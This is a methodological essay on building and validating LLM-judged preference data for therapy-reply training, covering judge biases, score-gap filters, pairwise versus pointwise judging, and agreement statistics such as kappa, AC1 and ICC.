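Here η is the step size and β is the constant that multiplies the logarithms in DPO. The sigmoid σ affects only the size of the step, which shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen reply. The direction of the step is δ, the difference between the two replies in every feature. If the chosen replies are more empathetic but are also longer and contain more praise, each step pushes the model towards all three. When one model writes both replies, much of its style cancels out in δ.

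PsyCoPref is vulnerable to this problem. The models whose replies GPT-4o chose most often differ from those whose replies it rejected most often, and models from institutions outside English-speaking countries lost more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because those institutions concentrate on other languages. A model trained on these pairs can partly succeed by imitating the style of some models and avoiding that of others. Developers can test for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected replies without showing it the client's message. If the classifier does well, the pairs can teach a model to favor a style regardless of what the client wrote.

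The pool should also exclude the judge. GPT-4o was both PsyCoPref's judge and one of the 20 models in its pool. Four models replied to each message, so GPT-4o scored its own reply for about one message in five. The pool also contained GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, and about half of the messages should have had at least one reply from these three OpenAI models.

Recent judge models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. PsyCoPref used ratings of four replies instead of rankings of eight, so its bias may be larger or smaller.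 Leaving the judge's model family out of the pool of models that generate replies avoids the problem with almost no downside.

### Whether to include human replies

PsyCoPref used no replies from human therapists, although CounselChat, one of its sources, has many. Adding them would widen the range of approaches, since models tend to answer in similar ways. A therapist might ask one short question where most models would offer sympathy, an explanation and an exercise.

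The judge might score most human replies low, in which case they would become the rejected replies in the pairs and DPO would teach the model to write less like a therapist. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges appeared to prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, mainly because of their length and language. In one experiment, long answers still scored well even when paired with unrelated questions.

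Human replies also vary in quality, so developers should not label them all "chosen". It is safer to have experts compare a small number of human and model replies before the judge labels the rest. If experts often prefer the human reply and the judge rarely does, developers should leave human replies out or have experts label the pairs that contain them.

### How wide the gap should be

Filters like PsyCoPref's remove the pairs on which a judge is least reliable. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that most of a judge's inconsistency comes from comparing texts of similar quality, and support this with a simulation and two collections of human-rated texts. They conclude that judges can be better at ranking than the usual consistency tests suggest. Dropping close pairs from preference data should therefore remove many wrong labels along with some right ones.

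Training experiments mostly favour wide gaps too. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on three sets of 5,000 pairs with different gaps and tested how well they followed instructions. On one test, SysBench, the models met 83.2% of the constraints after training on gaps of 3 or more, 82.9% with gaps of 2 and 80.9% with gaps of 1. Almost all of that improvement came from widening the gap from 1 to 2, while on the other test, Multi-IF, most of it came from widening the gap from 2 to 3 or more. The researchers think wide gaps help because a judge's occasional errors are less likely to reverse the order of a pair.

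*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern in image generators. Each prompt produced four images and so six pairs, as in PsyCoPref. Training on the pair with the widest gap worked best, training on the narrowest worked worst, and using all six fell in between. The paper also points out that DPO ignores the size of the gap. In the invented example, A against D counts as much as A against C, although the first gap is wider.

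*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) started with many replies to each prompt and chose pairs by how far each reply's reward was from the average. Well-separated pairs, for example with the rejected reply two standard deviations below the average, trained better models than pairs of the best and worst replies, which have the widest gap. A plausible reason is that the worst of many replies is often broken in some obvious way, so the model learns little from avoiding it. PsyCoPref has less of this problem because it has only four replies per message.

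No single threshold suits every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) presents a training method that reduces the influence of pairs with gaps above a cutoff, and the best cutoff depended on how much the gaps in the data varied. A setting that suited one dataset made a model trained on another perform badly and repeat itself. PsyCoPref's one-point threshold is therefore a poor guide for a different judge or rubric. It would leave many pairs if the judge used the whole scale but hardly any if the judge gave nearly every reply a 4 or 5.

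The gap also doesn't measure how else the replies differ. *DCRM* (2025) scores each pair by dividing the difference in reward by the distance between the texts. The distance combines the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other with the difference in the probabilities the starting model assigns them. A pair scores well if a small change in wording makes a large difference in quality. In counselling, that could be two nearly identical replies, one of which says "this could be anxiety" and the other "you have anxiety". The main difference DPO could learn from would then be the overconfident diagnosis.

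A wide gap protects against random errors much better than against errors repeated across principles. Suppose two replies are equally good and each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the errors on the seven principles are independent, they largely cancel out, and the overall scores differ by at least a full point less than 1% of the time. But if the judge repeats the same error on all seven principles for each reply, the scores differ by at least a full point about 31% of the time. A judge that favors long replies may therefore produce a wide gap between two equally good replies because one is longer.

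Judges can also exaggerate differences. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries (2026)* compared recent judges such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with medical specialists on the same head-to-head comparisons of clinical answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best model, but they ordered the others differently and reported more extreme differences between models. So a threshold based on the judge's scores can let through pairs that experts would consider nearly equal.

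### Scoring replies separately or comparing them

A pointwise judge receives one reply at a time and scores it, while a pairwise judge receives two and picks the better one. PsyCoPref combines the two approaches by giving GPT-4o all four replies together and having it rate each one.

The scoring method determines how many judge requests are needed. For four replies and seven principles, PsyCoPref's method takes seven requests. Scoring each reply separately on each principle takes 28. Comparing all six pairs on each principle takes 42, or 84 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

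Pairwise judging may be worth the expense because separate scores are often too coarse. Jin and colleagues chose it after early tests in which judges that scored each reply separately often gave similar replies identical scores. They showed the judge two replies at once and had it score both on four dimensions, then repeated this with the order swapped and averaged the results.

The best comparison of the two methods in a professional field comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated answers to 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting a reply brief or explaining a merger agreement to a client. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10.

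Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. For each task, the researchers told it to produce excellent, good and intermediate work, with these levels applied to six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgment. The researchers therefore had an intended ranking of the answers without having to decide in advance whether rubrics or comparisons measured quality better.

On some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level with a detailed rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On others, the same lawyer compared the three answers in pairs and had to choose a winner each time. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

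The comparisons came much closer to the intended order than the rubric scores did. After combining all the lawyers' judgments on a task, Yang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation with the intended order, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A comparison also took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

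These correlations make the difference look larger than it is for any one judgment. Combining the votes of many lawyers can produce the right order even if each lawyer is only slightly better than chance. Individual comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, counting ties as half. These percentages are more relevant than the correlations to preference data, where a judge may label each pair only once.

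The rubrics seem to have failed mainly because they often did not distinguish between the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers of different levels on a single criterion, they got the same score about three quarters of the time. An answer can mention every required clause and still be less useful than one that explains which clause matters most.

### What automated graders add

Yang and colleagues gave the same tasks to eight language models, all of which did better with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's rank correlation with the intended order was 0.421 for comparisons and −0.250 for rubrics, so its rubric scores tended slightly to reverse that order. The table shows how often the lawyers and five of the models favoured the answer that was meant to be better.

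| Grader | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The table doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than lawyers do, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A grader that always picked the longer text would have beaten every grader in the table. Another Claude model wrote the answers, so the Claude judges may also share its standard for "excellent" work.

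Length strongly influenced the lawyers too. In a follow-up, 12 of them judged 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage that remains when length plays no part and L is the advantage of being longer:

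before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. The length effect is not necessarily bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and risks. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers in other ways. Still, the study is weaker evidence for pairwise judging than the correlation of 0.908 suggests.

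GPT-5.4's poor rubric scores can be traced more specifically to the points it deducted. The rubrics added points for useful content and subtracted points for faults such as irrelevant or invented material. From intermediate to good to excellent answers, GPT-5.4 awarded more positive points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also subtracted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), leaving the excellent answers with the lowest total. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put excellent above intermediate on 83% of the tasks, up from 37%. Longer answers may contain more for a judge to penalize. If so, a safety veto could remove thorough replies more often than short, vague ones, and developers should check whether the replies it removes are unusually long.

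The study's other main limitation is how the quality levels were set. One model wrote everything, following instructions that raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real replies are more mixed, and one may be precise but incomplete. In a test with mixed levels, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58% against 45%), but no lawyers took part. The researchers also did not train any models, so they could not tell which kind of label produces better ones.

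### Why other studies disagree

Some later work supports pairwise judging. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured how reliably judges rank AI systems, with 1 as a perfect score. The reliability of pointwise rubric scoring had upper limits between 0.600 and 0.798, however many questions the test contained. Even cautious estimates for pairwise judging were higher, at 0.824 and 0.934. But pairwise judging introduced a bias toward the reply in the first position, which had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, larger than the typical difference between systems that the tests were meant to detect.

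Other studies suggest that the advantage of comparisons depends on how researchers use the scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons judged research papers better than separate scores did, but only because the separate scores fell in the wrong part of the scale. The advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for this. If the same is true of preference data, some of the problems with pointwise scores come from fixed thresholds such as PsyCoPref's one-point gap, and a threshold fitted to the judge's own scores would help. In law, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study of American exams in which a pairwise judge with a rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading.

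The strongest evidence against pairwise judging is that superficial features can sway it more than they sway separate scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families judge pairs of answers, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. On average, the rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. These judges are old, and the rewriting may sometimes have improved an answer. But all three features are common in model-written counselling replies, where flattery can easily pass for empathy.

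Pakull and colleagues found pairwise judging to be the weakest format in their audit of German hospital texts. This result may differ from the legal study's for several reasons. Medical texts often differ in one specific fact, such as a dose, which a judge can check against the record without seeing a second text. Putting two fluent texts side by side may shift the judge's attention to style. A forced choice is also arbitrary if both texts are correct or both contain an error. In the legal study, one answer was always meant to be better and was nearly always longer, so pairwise judges could use length as an easy cue. The hospital study also used only open-weight models, like the judges that Tripathi and colleagues found easy to distract.

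A judge can check each counselling reply separately for specific harms, such as encouraging someone to stop taking medication. It is easier to assess how well a reply responds to the client's feelings by comparing it with an alternative. A sensible procedure would therefore screen each reply for harm first and then compare the ones that pass.

### What to do with ties

PsyCoPref treats two replies scored less than one point apart as a tie and drops the pair. Pairwise judges need another method for finding ties, because they rarely declare one even when they have the option. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well, and the judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time. When the judges scored the same answers separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases.

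A common solution is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. With older or smaller judges, this can lose much of the data. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test whose judges included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, verdicts were consistent in only 59–73% of comparisons, depending on the language and the criterion. Newer judges lose fewer pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how many verdicts changed with the order, beyond the number expected by chance. The figures were 37 and 21 per 100 for two judges from 2024, but between 1 and 6 for five judges from 2026.

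Dropping ties is simple, but it discards useful information. A reward model can learn from a tie if the target probability in the Bradley–Terry formula is one half, because the penalty is then lowest when both replies have the same reward. Suppose experts consider a short reply and a long one equally good. Training on this tie pulls the two rewards together and works against a general preference for length. If developers drop it, the reward model trains only on pairs with a clear winner, and in many of those the winner may also be the longer reply.

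## Designing an expert spot-check and reading its result

PsyCoPref has more than 36,000 labelled pairs, and few developers can pay experts to review more than a few hundred. An expert spot-check uses a sample of that size to estimate how many of the judge's labels are wrong. The estimate holds only for the kinds of pairs in the sample. A judge that gives the same answer every time can still have a high percentage of agreement with the experts.

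Evaluations of judge models often involve few human experts or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. A second judge model is no substitute for experts. Models from one family share training data and therefore gaps in knowledge, so a judge can miss the same error as the model that wrote the reply, and another judge from that family would probably miss it too.

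### Choosing the pairs

The developer first has to decide whether to check the dataset or the judge. A sample from the finished dataset estimates the share of wrong labels in the training data. A sample from all the pairs the judge scored, including those the score-gap filter dropped, shows how good the judge is. The two figures can differ a lot because the filter removes the hardest comparisons. A developer considering lowering the filter's threshold needs the dropped pairs in the sample. Taking only one pair per client message also helps, because pairs from the same message can share a reply, and one odd reply would then count several times.

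With a simple random sample, experts spend most of their time on common, easy pairs. Stratified sampling divides the pairs into groups and draws a set number from each. It can be useful to group pairs by score gap, since labels are least certain where the gap is small, or by risk. A high-risk group might include messages from clients in crisis, questions about medication, and pairs whose chosen reply has a low rating for avoiding harm.

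*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate the number of expert reviews needed for a chosen precision, and how to divide them when a judge predicts expert ratings well in some groups and badly in others. In one example with two groups of 500 items, the judge's ratings account for 80% of the variation in expert ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. Kim's method combines the judge's ratings with the experts', and needs 94 expert reviews (33 in the first group and 61 in the second) to match the precision of 200 expert reviews without a judge. A badly chosen division needs 195 reviews for the same precision.

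The savings are much smaller when compared with a plan that samples both groups at the same rate. They are at most 12.9% in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when the judge's quality differs only moderately between the groups. So the main reason to stratify a preference dataset is to get a usable figure for each group, especially the rare and dangerous ones, rather than to save money on the overall figure.

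Oversampling distorts the overall agreement rate unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose the experts review 60 crisis pairs and agree with 70% of the labels, and review 140 other pairs and agree with 90%. Agreement across all 200 pairs is 84%. If crisis pairs make up only 2% of the dataset, the estimate for the whole dataset is 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 90%, or 89.6%. The write-up should include both this estimate and the 70% agreement on crisis pairs.

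The judge's verdicts can also define the groups. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, a judge marked about 79% of the checked facts as supported by the meeting. In a random sample, a person who answered "supported" every time would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time. The researchers therefore drew roughly equal numbers of facts that the judge had accepted and rejected, which reduced the agreement from always answering "supported" to about 50%.

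### Running the check

The experts should not know which model wrote a reply, how the judge scored it or which reply is labelled "chosen". *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who could see a model's suggestions drifted towards them. The study did not test specialists, who may be less easily swayed, but hiding the label has no downside.

Some developers show experts the judge's verdict to save effort. For *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of assistants that look for industrial defects, five experts saw GPT-5's score and explanation for each of 370 sampled answers and marked only whether they agreed. The paper acknowledges that blind scoring protects best against anchoring, but scoring blind would have required the experts to give five related scores per answer. That reason is weak for preference pairs, because picking the better of two replies takes little more effort than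 approving the judge's pick.

The order of the replies should be random in each pair, so that an expert's habit of favouring the left-hand reply is not mistaken for agreement or disagreement with the judge. Repeating a few pairs with the replies swapped shows how consistent each expert is.

At least two experts have to review the same pairs independently, because 80% agreement with a judge could be excellent or poor depending on how often experts agree with one another. Agreement between experts has to be measured on the same items the judge is checked on, because experts agree more on easy ones. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, for example, three legal experts each scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10 without seeing other scores. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and an average difference of about two points.

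*LEXam* then left out one expert at a time and tested whether the judge or that expert came closer to the average of the other two. The judge, a combination of several models, came closer in all three trials. This comparison is fair because the judge and the expert are both measured against the same average. Many studies instead compare the judge with an average of several people, but compare those people with one another individually. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found higher agreement between judge and humans than among humans, and suggests that this difference in method is probably why. An average smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's scores.

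Experts should also be able to call a tie. An expert who has to choose between two equally good replies may pick the warmer one out of habit, while the judge picks the longer one, and the disagreement looks like an error by the judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested how much forced choices matter when developers use human ratings to select a judge. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

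Ties make agreement figures hard to compare across studies. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same verdict on 66% of comparisons when a tie counted as a separate verdict. They agreed on 82% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie. A write-up should give both figures and the number of ties.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but two raters who answer at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa and AC1 both adjust for this with the same formula:

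coefficient = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is the raw agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two coefficients differ only in how they calculate Pe. Suppose an expert and a judge each mark replies as safe or unsafe, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that they mark as safe, with q as the average of the two. Then:

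kappa: Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

AC1: Pe = 2q(1 − q)

The following invented results, each for 100 replies, have the same raw agreement.

| | Unsafe replies common | Unsafe replies rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 46 | 90 |
| Only the expert says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the judge says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Both say unsafe | 46 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

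In the right-hand column, both raters call 94% of the replies safe. Two raters who labeled replies "safe" at that rate without reading them would agree 89% of the time, so kappa is low even though the raters agreed on 92% of the replies. AC1's chance level instead falls as one answer becomes more common, here to 11%, and is never more than 50%.

Real data can produce an even wider gap. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Raw agreement was 84%, AC1 was 0.88 and kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

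Vach and Gerke, whose 2023 paper is cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), disagree. They stress that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it measures something else and does not repair kappa. The invented example supports their caution. The judge caught two of the six unsafe replies that the expert found. A reader could not infer this from the AC1 of 0.91, and could infer from the kappa of 0.29 only that something was wrong. When one answer is rare, it is most useful to publish the four counts.

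Verbal labels for these numbers add little. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 at all.

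### Agreement on scores

When experts and judge give scores instead of picking a winner, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variance that comes from real differences between the replies by the total variance, which also includes the raters' errors. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish an absolute-agreement form, which counts a constant difference between raters as error, such as when one is systematically stricter, from a consistency form, which ignores it.

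Suppose an expert scores three replies 1, 2 and 3, and the judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. The ranking and spacing are identical, so the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC also counts the difference between the raters' averages, 2 and 4. This difference adds a variance of 2 to the variance of 1 between replies, so the ICC is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when each form is relevant. A constant difference between raters doesn't matter for finding the highest-rated and lowest-rated items, but it can change which items score above a fixed cutoff. Preference data can involve both comparisons and cutoffs. The score gap compares two replies scored by the same judge, so the judge's two extra points cancel. They don't cancel in a safety veto for replies rated 1 or 2, where the expert in the example would veto two of the three replies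 and the judge would veto none.

If the judge used too little of the scale and gave the three replies 3, 3.5 and 4, the ranking would still be right, but the consistency ICC would fall to 0.8.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms whenever the consistency figure is clearly higher, which indicates a systematic difference. Both forms depend on the sample as well as the raters. If the developer picks replies of very different quality, the ICC rises because the real differences between replies are larger, even though the judge has not changed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about its own figures, which come from a sample chosen to cover a wide range of scores.

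### PsyCoPref's check of 200 pairs

Zhang and colleagues hired two psychotherapists through the freelance platform Upwork to check GPT-4o's labels. Both therapists reviewed the same 200 pairs, drawn at random from the finished dataset, and gave a preference on each principle and overall. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labels are reliable.

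These totals reveal more than the average does. Assume that the therapists had to pick a winner each time, and let x be the number of pairs on which both endorsed the label. Then one therapist alone endorsed it on 184 − x pairs, the other alone on 170 − x, and both rejected it on 174 − x, because the therapists agree only when both endorse or both reject. The four numbers must add up to 200:

x + (184 − x) + (170 − x) + (174 − x) = 200

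This gives x = 164. Both therapists endorsed the label on 164 pairs, both rejected it on 10, and they disagreed on 26. The next table adds 95% confidence intervals. The kappa values hold if the better reply came first about half the time, which makes the chance level 50% and AC1 equal to kappa.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First therapist with the labels | 92% (87–95%) | 0.84 (0.75–0.90) |
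| Second therapist with the labels | 85% (79–89%) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Therapists with each other | 87% (82–91%) | 0.74 (0.63–0.82) |

On these pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the two therapists about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a good result for a judge from 2024. The interval for the 88.5% average is about 85–92%, wider than it would be for 400 independent verdicts, because both therapists reviewed the same 200 pairs.

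If a label counts as wrong only when both therapists reject it, 5% of the labels are wrong, with an interval of about 3–9%. If one rejection is enough, the rate is 18%. In a training set of 34,329 pairs, those rates would mean about 1,700 and 6,200 wrong labels. The therapists split on 26 labels, and because one qualified therapist agreed with GPT-4o on each, these are not simply GPT-4o's errors. The first therapist sided with the label on 20 of them and the second on 6. If the two were equally likely to side with the label, a difference at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. A developer who had hired only one therapist would have reported 92% agreement with the first or 85% with the second.

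The 10 labels that both therapists rejected deserve the closest reading. If the therapists had rejected labels independently, at their rates of 8% and 15%, they would both have rejected only two or three of the 200. The higher count suggests that many of these 10 labels have a real fault. The pairs may show a pattern, such as a chosen reply that is too long or gives advice too early, and a developer could then search the rest of the data for it.

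The coefficients depend on how the answers are coded. If each therapist's answer is coded as "label right" or "label wrong", instead of "first reply" or "second reply", raw agreement between the therapists is still 87%. But "label right" is now by far the more common answer, so kappa falls from 0.74 to 0.37 and AC1 rises to 0.84. The lower kappa measures how well the therapists agree on which labels are wrong, which is a harder test. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the write-up includes the answer categories used to calculate it.

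### What the 88.5% does not cover

All 200 pairs had passed the score-gap filter, so the result doesn't support using GPT-4o's verdicts on the three quarters of candidate pairs that the filter dropped. In a later check without the filter, Zhang and colleagues had therapists compare replies from the trained model with replies from GPT-4o. The judge and the therapists agreed 82.5% of the time.

Even the 82.5% agreement is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o preferred the trained model in about 82% of comparisons across the test's two conditions. If the therapists preferred it equally often but for unrelated reasons, they and GPT-4o would still have agreed about 70% of the time. Correcting for that chance agreement would put kappa near 0.4.

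Because the labels only rank replies, it is worth asking the experts whether they would send the chosen reply to this client, which takes a few seconds to answer once they have read the pair. They can also mark how serious each wrong label is, since one label that favours encouragement to stop lithium could do more harm than ten that favour a slightly clumsy reply.

The largest gap is in messages from clients in danger. Crisis and safety messages are 2% of PsyCoPref's prompts, so a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about four of them, if the pairs cover topics in the same proportions as the prompts. The chance of getting two or fewer is roughly one in four. Messages about self-harm make up less than 1% of the prompts, and about one in six such samples would contain none. Zhang and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for these messages, and one based on four pairs would have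 meant very little.

### How many rare cases a check needs

Suppose the experts find no wrong labels among the four crisis pairs. If the true error rate is u, the chance that n randomly chosen pairs are all correct is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For n = 4, the limit is 53%. A judge that got half of all crisis pairs wrong would still label four in a row correctly about 6% of the time.

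A simple approximation for larger samples is 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends only for samples above 30. It gives 5% for 60 clean pairs, which is almost exact, but 75% for four, which is far too high.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to plan the check. The table shows how many crisis pairs the experts must review without finding an error to rule out a given error rate. The last column shows how large a random sample must be to contain that many pairs if crisis messages make up 2% of the data.

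| Error rate to rule out | Crisis pairs needed | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 700 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 2% | 149 | 7,450 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |

Drawing crisis pairs separately makes this affordable. PsyCoPref should contain about 700 of them, so a developer could sample 59 and still keep the total near 200 reviews. The cost depends mostly on who does the reviewing. Zhang and colleagues paid each therapist $1,500 in total, or about $60 an hour, whereas a later therapy study paid clinicians $300 an hour.

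The minimum sample sizes allow no errors, so a good judge can easily fail the check by chance. If the judge's true error rate on crisis pairs is 1%, a sample of 59 will be free of errors only 55% of the time. Allowing one error raises the sample needed to rule out a 5% error rate from 59 to 93, but the same judge would then pass about three times in four. The developer should decide how many errors to permit, and whether one expert's rejection counts as an error, before anyone sees the results.

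### When a constant answer agrees 70% of the time

A better-designed check than PsyCoPref's shows how misleading raw agreement can be. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 people who had recently experienced a mental health disorder and turned their answers into patient profiles. GPT-5 played these patients and ranked replies, and the team used the rankings to train a therapy model. GPT-5 then compared the trained model with the original, and the majority vote of 50 simulated patients decided each comparison.

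Six licensed clinicians reviewed 100 of the test questions. They saw the patient's message with the two replies side by side, in random order and without the models' names. They worked from written definitions of safety, overall preference and five other criteria, and could call a tie. For each question, the reply with more clinician votes won. The expert baseline was how often a clinician agreed with the majority of the other five.

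On overall preference, the judge agreed with the clinician majority on 70.3% of the questions that did not end in a tie, compared with an expert baseline of 65.5%. However, it picked the trained model on every one of these questions, so kappa was zero. Beikzadeh and colleagues still conclude that the judge performs within the range of human reliability.

The judge and the clinician majority agreed on the trained model for 64 questions. Since 64 is 70.3% of 91, this implies that 91 questions had a clear majority. On the other 27, the clinicians preferred the untrained model, and the judge disagreed with them every time. Always picking the trained model, without reading the replies, would also have scored 70.3% and beaten the expert baseline. The judge's lead over the clinicians could also be due to chance, since the interval around 70.3% runs from about 60% to 79%.

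Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute the kappa of zero to the imbalance in the answers and point to AC1, which was much higher, at about 0.60 when calculated from the counts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa also fell to 0.000 in some comparisons because one human annotator always gave the more common answer. The judge's kappa of zero shows that its verdicts carried no information about where the trained model was worse, though it doesn't mean the judge chose at random. The judge did not know which model had written which reply, so it must have responded to something in the text. If the verdicts had been used as preference labels, all 27 errors would have pushed training in the same direction.

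Kappa would not have exposed this if the researchers had recorded the answers as "left reply" or "right reply". Because the order was random, chance agreement would have been about 50% and kappa about 0.41 for the same verdicts. A more dependable safeguard is to calculate how often simple rules would have agreed with the experts on the same pairs, such as always choosing the trained model's reply, the longer reply, or the largest model's reply. The judge's agreement with experts is informative only to the extent that it exceeds that of the best rule.

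Beikzadeh and colleagues selected the 100 questions to match the judge's verdicts on the full test. On overall preference, the trained model had won almost every time. There were hardly any verdicts against it to sample, so a different choice of questions could not have solved the problem. Two models of similar quality would have made a harder test. The team ran one such comparison, between two of its trained models, but used crowdworkers instead of clinicians.

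The safety result is more informative, although the raw figure is nearly the same. The judge's safety verdicts split about 54% to 46% between the two models, so it was not always picking the same one. It agreed with the clinician majority 71.6% of the time, against an expert baseline of 80.0%. The clinicians agreed with one another more on safety than on overall preference, though not strongly on either. With at most 100 questions, the judge's figure is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points. The 8.4-point shortfall, on the criterion where mistakes matter most, could therefore be close to zero or twice as large.

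## What expert checks have found about judge models

PsyCoPref's labels agreed fairly well with two therapists' judgments, while the judge that Beikzadeh and colleagues tested never detected when the trained model had done worse. Results elsewhere vary just as much, from almost perfect agreement with experts in some studies to little better than guessing in others. The choice of judge explains part of this variation, but the kind of question seems to explain more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with physicians on 93% of its verdicts about a hospital assistant's answers, but its safety scores for counselling replies agreed poorly with experts' scores.

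### Behaviour that is visible in the text

Judge models agree with experts most often when they only have to check whether a reply did a specific thing. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that answers surgical patients' questions at two Mayo Clinic sites. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They first decided whether the question was on a topic the assistant was meant to handle, such as fasting or wound care. If it was, the answer had to be accurate, complete and safe. The assistant had to decline or redirect any other question, such as one about insurance.

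The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same one of four categories as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges (kappa of 0.852). The high share of good responses does not explain this agreement. The physicians approved 72.2% of the assistant's responses, so a judge that approved every response would have agreed with them that often on whether a response was correct, while Gemini agreed 93.4% of the time. It caught 322 of the 357 faulty responses (90.2%) and wrongly faulted 50 of the 928 good ones (5.4%).

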